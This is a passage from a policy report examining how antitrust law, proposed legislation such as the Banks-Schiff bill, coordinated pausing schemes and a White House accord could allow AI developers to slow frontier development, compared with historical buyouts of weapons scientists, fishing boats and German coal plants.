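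The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit over it. The Act would suit a joint laboratory for testing dangerous models, but its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of the members' products. It also excludes most restrictions on what members research outside the project. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and allow for review.

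Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act of 1950 offer much stronger protection. The federal government can bring competitors together to address a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims and against claims from customers whose contracts they had to break to comply. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate the supply of masks and other medical goods during the pandemic.

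An agreement to produce less would be an unusual use of a law meant to secure supplies, and someone might challenge it. It would also need the support of an administration whose president had dismissed the danger. But officials would have to sponsor the agreement and supervise the meetings, which partly answers the objection that companies would be writing rules in private.

| Route | Can rivals share threat information? | Can they agree on a pace? | Main weakness |
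|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law alone | Usually, if they keep to technical matters | At high risk | No certainty in advance |
| Business review letter | Yes, if the department approves | Possibly, for a narrow pause | Others can still sue |
| 2014 statement | Yes, about cyber threats | No | Guidance only |
| Joint research Act | Yes, as part of joint research | Probably not | Excludes limits on members' products |
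| Defense Production Act | Yes | Possibly | Needs a willing administration |
| Banks-Schiff bill | Yes | Yes, after giving notice | Not law |

### The Banks-Schiff bill

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by U.S. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Adam Schiff (D-California), is the only proposal here that expressly permits an agreed slowdown. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI security risks. A separate clause would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce those risks.

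The bill's list of risks includes theft by China and certain other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure and AI that escapes human control. AI that improves itself also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others. Companies could therefore agree to slow recursive self-improvement because they might lose control of it, but not because it would put too many people out of work.

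Before they started, the companies would have to tell the Antitrust Division which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They would not need its approval, so they could react within days if they discovered a dangerous weakness. They could also begin a long slowdown that no official had agreed to, and the public might not know about it because the bill keeps the notice confidential.

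If sued, the companies would still have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement that served another purpose was insubstantial. If a finance director had written in an email that a six-month delay would save $2 billion in computing costs, the customers' lawyers would put it at the centre of their case. Almost any slowdown saves money or protects sales of an older model, so even honest companies might find the exclusive-purpose test hard to pass.

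The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration that feared China more than accidents could argue that a slowdown would do this. Because the court would decide, the companies would have some protection against a sudden change of policy. A related House proposal by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, would have given officials more power by denying protection if the attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

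The senators seldom drew attention to the clause on delays. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the press release that launched the bill on 23 July, describes it as a way for companies to share information and coordinate defences against Chinese espionage and other threats, and never mentions a slowdown. In the release, Google praises threat-intelligence sharing and work on standards, so its support for the bill does not show that it wants developers to agree on a pace. Another supporter of the bill, the Alliance for Secure AI, later joined the November lawsuit against Google and four other developers.

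### Its fate in the defence bill

Schiff and Banks also tried to attach their exemption to the annual defence bill. They filed a joint amendment on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 801*, 2026). Like Grassley's whistleblower amendment, it lay on the table and was never debated. In September, Gold reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but the final law may not include it.

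By the start of December, the House and the Senate had not agreed on a final text. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as the defence budget, which was also in dispute. No public report seems to show whether negotiators will keep, drop or rewrite the antitrust exemption.

The separate Banks-Schiff bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

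### "We stop if the others do"

A developer can avoid pausing alone by promising to pause only if its rivals make the same promise. Suppose five companies each promise to pause for three months once all five have signed. If only four sign, nobody has to pause, so nobody falls behind by pausing. This works well when each company would like to pause but fears that the others won't, and less well when a company would profit by cheating after the others have paused.

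A conditional offer between rivals can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 1982 the president of American Airlines told the head of Braniff, a competing airline, that if Braniff raised its fares by 20%, American would raise its own the next morning. Braniff's head, who had recorded the call, refused. An appeals court later held that the offer could amount to attempted monopolisation. An AI company that publicly offered to slow down if its rivals did would have a more sympathetic motive, but its lawyers would still worry, especially if the rivals replied. Each company would be much safer telling Congress that it would accept a pause that applied to everyone.

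In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed a more detailed arrangement, which Felstead examines. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. None of them publishes related research. They investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

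This is narrower than a general slowdown, because a company could keep working on models without the dangerous ability. It also gives developers a shared reason to stop, so they needn't agree on how dangerous AI is overall. But they would have to define a "similar" model, and a company might say its own was different. A developer that had fallen behind could also train a dangerous model on purpose, fail the test and stop everyone else.

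Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which carry different legal risks:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. This creates little antitrust risk if each company really decides for itself.
- Developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models and to pause after a failure. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat the contract as an illegal restriction of output.
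- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. A court could still find a joint restriction, though objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the companies' defence.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

In the voluntary version, the only penalty for carrying on is bad publicity, which a company may accept in order to win the race. A contract could include a fine, but it would have to be large. Suppose secret training during a pause would be worth $4 billion to a developer, and an auditor has a 50% chance of discovering it. If the developer keeps what it gained even when caught, a fine below $8 billion will not deter it.

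Cartels also use monitoring and penalties to stop their members from cheating. Measures like these make a private slowdown more reliable, but they also make it more clearly an agreement, so it needs more legal protection. A vague understanding between chief executives might be harder to challenge in court, but none of them could rely on it.

Developers also need an outside judge to decide when they can resume. If each developer decided when its own model was safe, the least careful would return first and put pressure on the rest. A shared auditor could let all of them restart together, though that would punish a company that had finished its repairs early. Letting each one resume once it passed the audit would reward quick repairs but start another race to satisfy the auditor.

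Embedded evaluators could help with verification because they would see training as well as finished models. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have so far had less access than the companies promised, partly because developers want to protect their trade secrets. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Rivals who relied on Accenture to confirm that Anthropic had stopped might want someone other than Anthropic to pay it.

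### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

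Press accounts of the accord mention no test result or capability level that would require the companies to slow down. The next table compares the accord with coordinated pausing and with the minimum that the Banks-Schiff bill would require of an agreement.

| | Coordinated pausing | Agreement under Banks-Schiff | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A failed safety test | A listed risk that the companies name | None reported |
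| Verification | Outside testers or a shared auditor | None required | An external auditor |
| Penalty | Depends on the version | None required | None |
| Terms for resuming | Agreed safety thresholds | None required | None reported |

The accord could still help with a later slowdown, because auditors who already knew the companies could check a pause faster. It also brought in Meta, whose chief executive had seen no need for a general slowdown. Each company apparently keeps its own timetable, so the accord itself creates little antitrust risk.

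The president's signature would not protect the companies if they used the accord to privately agree on a pace of development. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity. They would have needed permission under a law passed by Congress, and AI companies would need the same.

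### Developers in other countries

An American exemption would not bind foreign authorities. If OpenAI and Anthropic delayed a model they would otherwise have sold in Europe, the European Commission could investigate even if Congress had allowed the delay. China's competition law also forbids agreements to restrict the development of new technology, although it allows exemptions. Companies planning a worldwide slowdown would need permission from several governments, or at least some assurance that those governments would not object.

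Foreign developers that stayed outside the agreement could also use the time to catch up. By Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China, a year's pause might erase it. But Chinese companies might slow down too. Banks's office says that Chinese actors have used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Developers that learn from American models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving. Mowshowitz also doubts that China would push far beyond the current frontier by itself.

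Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, while also seeking agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement in his September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would need access to the computers or their records.

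China's first response was hostile. The technology blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Export controls make that accusation more plausible, but an American slowdown would be riskier without them.

The New Indian Express also cites a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a country that is behind may keep racing while the leader pauses. The lagging country stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but a shortage of chips does not have the same effect. If the model is right, evidence about accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could do more than export controls to persuade Chinese developers to slow down. Sharing such evidence would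 also raise fewer antitrust problems than agreeing on a pace, provided American companies left out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

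## Has helping scientists, states and firms to quit worked before?

Governments have paid weapons scientists, boat owners and power companies to stop what they were doing, and the money has usually helped for a while. The rules that came with the money largely determined whether the change lasted. Promises to protect a country after it disarms have a worse record.

### Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons saw their pay shrink or stop. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In February 1992 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, announced a centre to help these experts move into civilian research, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010). The EU, Japan, Russia and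 the United States signed an agreement that year to found the centre, called the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). The agreement took effect in March 1994, but only provisionally, because Russia's parliament had not ratified it, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

The ISTC funded civilian projects that the scientists proposed, and monitored the work. *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (National Research Council, 2013) reports that it had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants. That is roughly $11,600 per person over almost two decades, which is a small sum, though Russian salaries were also low.

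For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to test whether Western help made weapons scientists less likely to sell their expertise. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may have caused the difference, but the scientists who applied for them may also have already been friendlier to the West. Scientists who said they would consider such a job might also never take one.

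Few Russian weapons scientists seem to have gone to work for hostile governments. Schweitzer (2000), the ISTC's first director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Many therefore left weapons work without turning to a hostile government, and not all of them did so because of the ISTC.

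Some cases were worrying. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a former director of a biological weapons institute who wrote that he was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy. About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons programme emigrated, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that investigators suspected a veteran of a Soviet nuclear weapons institute of helping Iran. He denied it and said his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

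Knowledge could also leak without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the risk increasingly came from foreigners who trained at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

The main criticism of the ISTC was that its scientists didn't have to quit weapons work. A National Academies review cites a 1995 report by Congress's audit body, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), which praised the centre's start but noted that a grant might cover only part of a scientist's time. Most recipients still worked for weapons institutes. A physicist could spend three days a week on a civilian laser and two on warheads, and the ISTC could check only the laser work. Another National Academies text adds that the ISTC could not stop determined espionage,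 and that one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American atomic bomb project, could do great damage.

Russia eventually lost interest. From about 2006 its officials said the work of redirecting weapons scientists was complete, according to Schweitzer (2012). President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010, and the centre's Moscow office closed in 2015, when its secretariat moved to Kazakhstan. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits 1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* explains that Russia's economy had recovered and the crisis that prompted the programme had long passed. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* also blames the declining political influence of Russian scientists, who had been the programme's natural defenders.

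A sister centre in Ukraine lost its American backing more recently, when the Trump administration ordered the United States on 7 January 2026 to leave 66 international organisations, including the centre (Euromaidan Press, *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*, 2026). Scientists could rely on a grant they had already received, but nobody could promise them that the programme would still exist in ten years.

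### Three countries that disarmed

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without a formal bargain. It had secretly built six bombs by the time President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Workers took the bombs apart, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. De Klerk revealed the bombs' existence only in March 1993.

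International inspectors then compared the country's stock of enriched uranium with the records of the plant that had made it, and visited the places where engineers had built the bombs. They found no sign that any uranium was missing. The government had already destroyed the bomb designs, which kept them from spreading but also removed evidence the inspectors could have used.

South Africa quickly returned to good standing. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on the day South Africa joined the treaty, and in 1995 the country entered the group of states that control nuclear exports. But the conditions in the American sanctions law concerned apartheid, the system of white minority rule, not nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much disarmament alone would have achieved.

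Historians also disagree about de Klerk's motives. He said the bombs had lost their purpose when the Cold War ended and Cuban troops, who had fought South African forces in Angola, left that country. Others suspect that his government didn't want a future black-led government to inherit the bombs. Either motive would help explain why the decision lasted, because South Africa had its own reasons to disarm and did not depend on another country's promise.

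When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, though Moscow kept the launch codes. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for aid from the United States and fuel from Russia for its nuclear power stations. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credits American diplomacy and promises of assistance for Ukraine's decision, and for similar decisions by Kazakhstan and Belarus.

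In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" instead of "guarantees", because a guarantee might have obliged the United States to fight.

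The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, arguing that it owed nothing to the new government in Kyiv, which it said had come to power through a coup. It invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, set no penalty for a violation, and Russia could veto action by the Security Council. What Ukraine received while it was handing over the warheads, such as reactor fuel, was much safer than a promise about its borders that had to last forever.

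Some people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it needed them to deter Russia. In 2023 Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum as president, said he regretted persuading Ukraine to give them up. Other scholars reply that Ukraine could not have launched the missiles without lengthy technical work, could barely afford to maintain them, and would have faced isolation for trying to keep them. On that view, Ukraine's mistake was accepting weak assurances, though it isn't clear that it could have obtained stronger ones.

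Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had spent nine months in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and two months before the announcement officials had intercepted a ship carrying parts for a uranium enrichment plant to Libya. In return, he could expect an end to sanctions and isolation. American aircraft carried nuclear equipment to Tennessee, and international inspectors checked what remained. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

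During an uprising in 2011, NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government concluded that the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. But nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and his nuclear programme had been years away from a bomb. He had also broken the deal by hiding chemical weapons from inspectors, and the new government found them.

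Officials in the Bush administration said the invasion of Iraq had frightened Gaddafi into disarming. Critics point out that he had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s and had offered to discuss his weapons before the war. If fear persuaded him, an offer to a reluctant AI developer may need a threat behind it, whereas if he mainly wanted to trade with the West again, attractive terms of return could be enough.

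### Buying out fishing boats

When many fishing boats share one stock of fish, their owners have a reason to race each other, buying bigger engines to catch the fish before someone else does. The stock shrinks, and the owners are left with more boats than they need. Governments have responded with buybacks, which pay owners to give up their boats or permits.

GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) compared three American buyback programmes. The one in New England spent $24.4 million on 79 boats that had caught 19% of the region's cod, haddock and similar fish. But it removed fewer than 5% of the permits. Many of the rest belonged to people who hardly fished, and the programme did nothing to stop them from fishing more. Sixty-two inactive boats soon began fishing. Judging by their size and engines, they could replace up to two-thirds of the capacity the government had bought.

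The actual damage was smaller at first, since by 1998 those boats were catching only about a tenth as much as the 79 had. Some sellers had also used the government's money to buy other boats and come back, which cancelled another 5% of the reduction. Of the 54 sellers whom the GAO interviewed, 26 were still fishing for the same kinds of fish and only six had retired. Nine had switched mainly to lobster, which was also overfished in much of the area.

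In the Bering Sea, a 1998 law required the government to buy nine of the 30 factory trawlers, which catch and process fish on board. It had eight scrapped and banned the ninth from American fishing. The same law kept out additional factory trawlers and encouraged the owners of the remaining 21 to form a cooperative that gave each member a fixed share of the catch. Since members could no longer gain by fishing faster, the cooperative voluntarily withdrew four more trawlers.

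| Buyback | Cost | What left | Protection against return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England groundfish, 1995–98 | $24.4 million | 79 boats | None |
| Washington salmon, 1995–98 | About $14 million | 827 permits | Some sellers barred for ten years |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | $90.2 million | 9 factory trawlers | Ban on additional trawlers, fixed shares |
| Pacific groundfish, 2003 | $46 million | 91 boats | Boats permanently barred from fishing |

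The Washington reductions lasted through 1998, but mainly because there were fewer salmon to catch and they sold for less. Many unused permits remained, so boats could return if the fishing improved.

The Pacific programme set its prices through a reverse auction, in which sellers compete by asking for less. Officials divided each boat's past annual revenue by its owner's bid and accepted the highest scores first (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026, *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*). A boat that had earned $300,000 a year and asked for $500,000 would beat one that had earned $100,000 and asked for $250,000. Ranking bids this way removed more fishing for each dollar and kept the programme from spending its budget on idle boats. The government accepted 91 of 108 offers.

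The owners who stayed paid for most of it. The government contributed $10 million and lent the other $36 million, which the remaining owners were to repay over 30 years through a fee on their catch. Strabo and colleagues estimate that these owners earned about $24 million more over the first seven years, after fees and running costs. The gains went mainly to ports where many competitors had left, while owners elsewhere paid the fee and gained little.

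At the time of the buyback, managers also announced that they would later divide the catch into fixed shares based on each boat's catch up to 2003, so owners couldn't win a larger share by fishing harder in the meantime. Any limit on AI training would need a similar rule. If a developer's allowance depended on how many chips it owned when the limit began, each developer would hurry to buy more.

Buybacks can also pay people who have already stopped. In a 2008 auction of salmon permits in southeast Alaska, a $3 million grant paid for 35 permits, more than 80% of which had not been used to land fish in five years, according to Criddle. The average price was about $86,000, while the official estimate of a permit's value was $65,600. Retiring an idle permit stops its owner from returning when fish prices rise, but it doesn't reduce the current catch.

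*Fisheries Buybacks* warns that people may also invest more if they expect the government to limit their losses. It describes a related problem in Norway, where boat owners reportedly dropped a plan to finance their own buyback after learning that the authorities might pay for one. An offer to buy out AI developers could similarly encourage someone to found a company in the hope of being bought out.

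### Paying German coal plants to close

Germany used reverse auctions to close its hard-coal power stations and smaller plants that burned lignite, or brown coal. A commission of industry, unions, environmental groups and coal regions had proposed the auctions in 2019, partly to avoid lawsuits like those that followed an earlier decision to speed up the closure of nuclear plants, which ended in settlements of more than €2.4 billion. The 2020 Coal Exit Act put the auctions into law and made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal energy regulator, responsible for running them.

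*Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) describes how the payments were set. Each owner secretly named a price per megawatt of capacity. The regulator divided that price by the plant's average annual carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt, accepted the lowest results first and paid each winner what it had asked. Suppose a modern plant asked for €100,000 per megawatt and emitted 4,000 tonnes per megawatt a year, while an old one asked for €60,000 and emitted 1,500 tonnes. The regulator would accept the modern plant first, because its price works out at €25 per tonne of annual emissions, compared with €40 for the old one.

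That formula favoured closing modern plants, which pollute less for each unit of electricity but run for more hours and so had higher emissions per megawatt of capacity. Three of Germany's newest units, two of which had opened in 2015, won in the first round and closed, while older and dirtier plants stayed open and ran more. A subsidy for AI developers to stop could make the same mistake if it measured danger badly. If it ranked developers by the computing power they used, for example, it might pay a careful company to stop and leave a smaller, reckless one in business.

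Owners also had a reason not to wait, because the maximum price fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first round to €89,000 in the last. From the fifth round, if too few owners made offers, the regulator could order the oldest plants to stop burning coal without compensation. Having first offered owners money made this power easier to defend in court.

Over seven rounds of tenders, the owners of 41 German coal plants with about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity accepted payment to stop burning coal, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). Three more plants, with 1.4 gigawatts, were ordered to stop without compensation. The first five rounds cost taxpayers about €700 million (Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023)). RWE and LEAG, the two companies that dominate lignite, negotiated €2.6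 billion and €1.75 billion for closing their larger plants, because the regulator could not hold a useful auction with only two main bidders.

Some of the money probably went to plants that were about to close. A winning bid of €0 in the second round suggests that at least one owner was ready to stop for nothing. Scott and colleagues also suspect that a few owners kept loss-making plants open to collect a payment, but think this was rare because it was risky. Keeping a plant running cost about €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt a year, so an owner who expected €100,000 might have thought it worth waiting a year or two.

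Much of the capacity also came back. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas became scarce and Germany let plants that had won closure payments return to the market. The permission ran until spring 2024 and depended on the gas emergency. By January 2023, 12 units with 40% of the capacity bought so far had said they would return, according to Frontier Economics' *How (Not) to Auction the Phase-Out of Coal* (2023). The government that had paid the owners to leave had changed its mind, so they were not cheating by returning. A government that had paid an AI developer to stop might also change its mind if China released a much stronger model.

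High electricity prices made closing less attractive. Three of the four rounds before January 2023 drew too few offers, and the highest successful bids reached the legal maximum. Each closure can also make the remaining plants more profitable, because less supply means higher prices. AI developers would have the same reason to stay, since each one that left would improve the prospects of the rest.

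Coal plants have also been closed without compensation for their owners. Scott and colleagues note that Britain made coal uncompetitive by introducing an extra charge on power stations' carbon emissions in 2013. They attribute the difference from Germany partly to the greater political weight of unions, utilities and heavy industry there. *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) describes compensation as a "pay-to-break" policy that may be politically easier than making polluters pay.

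### Would this work for AI?

A researcher who stops working on AI still knows how to do it, so AI resembles weapons science more than fishing. Officials can scrap a trawler or weigh enriched uranium, but they can't check that someone has forgotten a training method. A company could also delete a model's weights and secretly keep a copy. Officials can instead verify present activity, such as where a researcher works or whether a data centre is training a large model.

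South Africa's nuclear expertise remained after the country gave up its bombs. In 2004 investigators found parts of a uranium enrichment plant at an engineering company near Johannesburg, where workers had built them for Libya. One of the businessmen later convicted in South Africa had earlier supplied the country's own nuclear programme. Paying AI researchers in instalments for as long as they stayed out of frontier development would give them a continuing reason not to return, but it could not stop them from sharing what they knew.

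The ISTC's small grants would mean little to AI researchers, because many are already well paid and can find other work. The grants persuaded Soviet scientists partly because they had so little money. Replacing $2.5 million in unvested shares for each of 1,000 AI researchers would cost $2.5 billion, almost three times what the ISTC had spent on projects for 74,000 people. The first researchers to accept would probably be those who already wanted to leave. Their employers could then hire replacements, much as inactive boats replaced those bought out in New England.

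The ISTC's approach might suit a different group, those who want to leave but whose skills, visa or research depend on a large AI company. They may need a laboratory, computing power and colleagues more than a large payment. Several former employees who criticised AI companies found such work on their own, but a centre with stable funding could make the move less risky for lesser-known people.

Payments to whole companies face a similar problem of scale. Germany's first five auctions cost less than five days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. There are also few frontier developers, so a government would probably have to negotiate with each one, as Germany did with its lignite companies. If the government doesn't know what a developer would accept, it is likely to pay too much or fail to reach a deal.

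The buyer would also have to decide which activities the payment should end. A German plant that won an auction could switch to gas or biomass and keep operating. A developer paid to stop training larger models could keep selling its existing ones too, which would make the exit cheaper. But if it rented its unused chips to a rival, the payment might achieve nothing.

Rivals in other countries could undo even a well-designed buyout. *Buybacks in Fisheries* reports that when Italy bought out some of its own boats, other countries expanded their fleets. A buyback that included several countries did better. If the United States paid Anthropic to stop, its American rivals might agree to a limit, but DeepSeek would have no obligation to follow.

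Other governments might also recruit the people who left. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries outside the United States and China could build competitive frontier models together. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in such countries, and suggests that governments "call home" leading researchers. For someone trying to slow the race, a researcher who leaves San Francisco to build a frontier model in Europe has only moved to another competitor.

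### Proposals to pay AI developers

Detailed public proposals to pay AI developers or researchers to stop are hard to find. The closest may be in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which responds to the July 2026 employees' letter and suggests that governments first define when automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. If the industry crosses that threshold, governments would give companies incentives to redirect their resources. Those incentives could be payments, but also penalties or tax rules.

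Some charitable funders already pay people to retrain for AI safety research, which resembles the ISTC's work, but recipients don't have to promise never to return to frontier development. Windfall clauses, under which a successful developer would share very large profits, could also compensate a company that left the race. They would pay out only if someone won, so they would do little for a company that needed money to survive a pause.

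Proposals are lacking probably in part because few voters would want to pay some of the world's most valuable companies to stop doing something dangerous. In the Pacific fishery, the boats that stayed repaid most of the cost from their own catch. A levy on the remaining AI developers' revenue could raise money in the same way.

The developers could not safely arrange such payments among themselves. Drug companies have sometimes paid rivals to delay cheaper versions of medicines, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals can violate antitrust law. Owners in the Pacific fishery could pay competitors to leave because Congress had authorised the buyback, and 85% of those who voted had approved it in a referendum.
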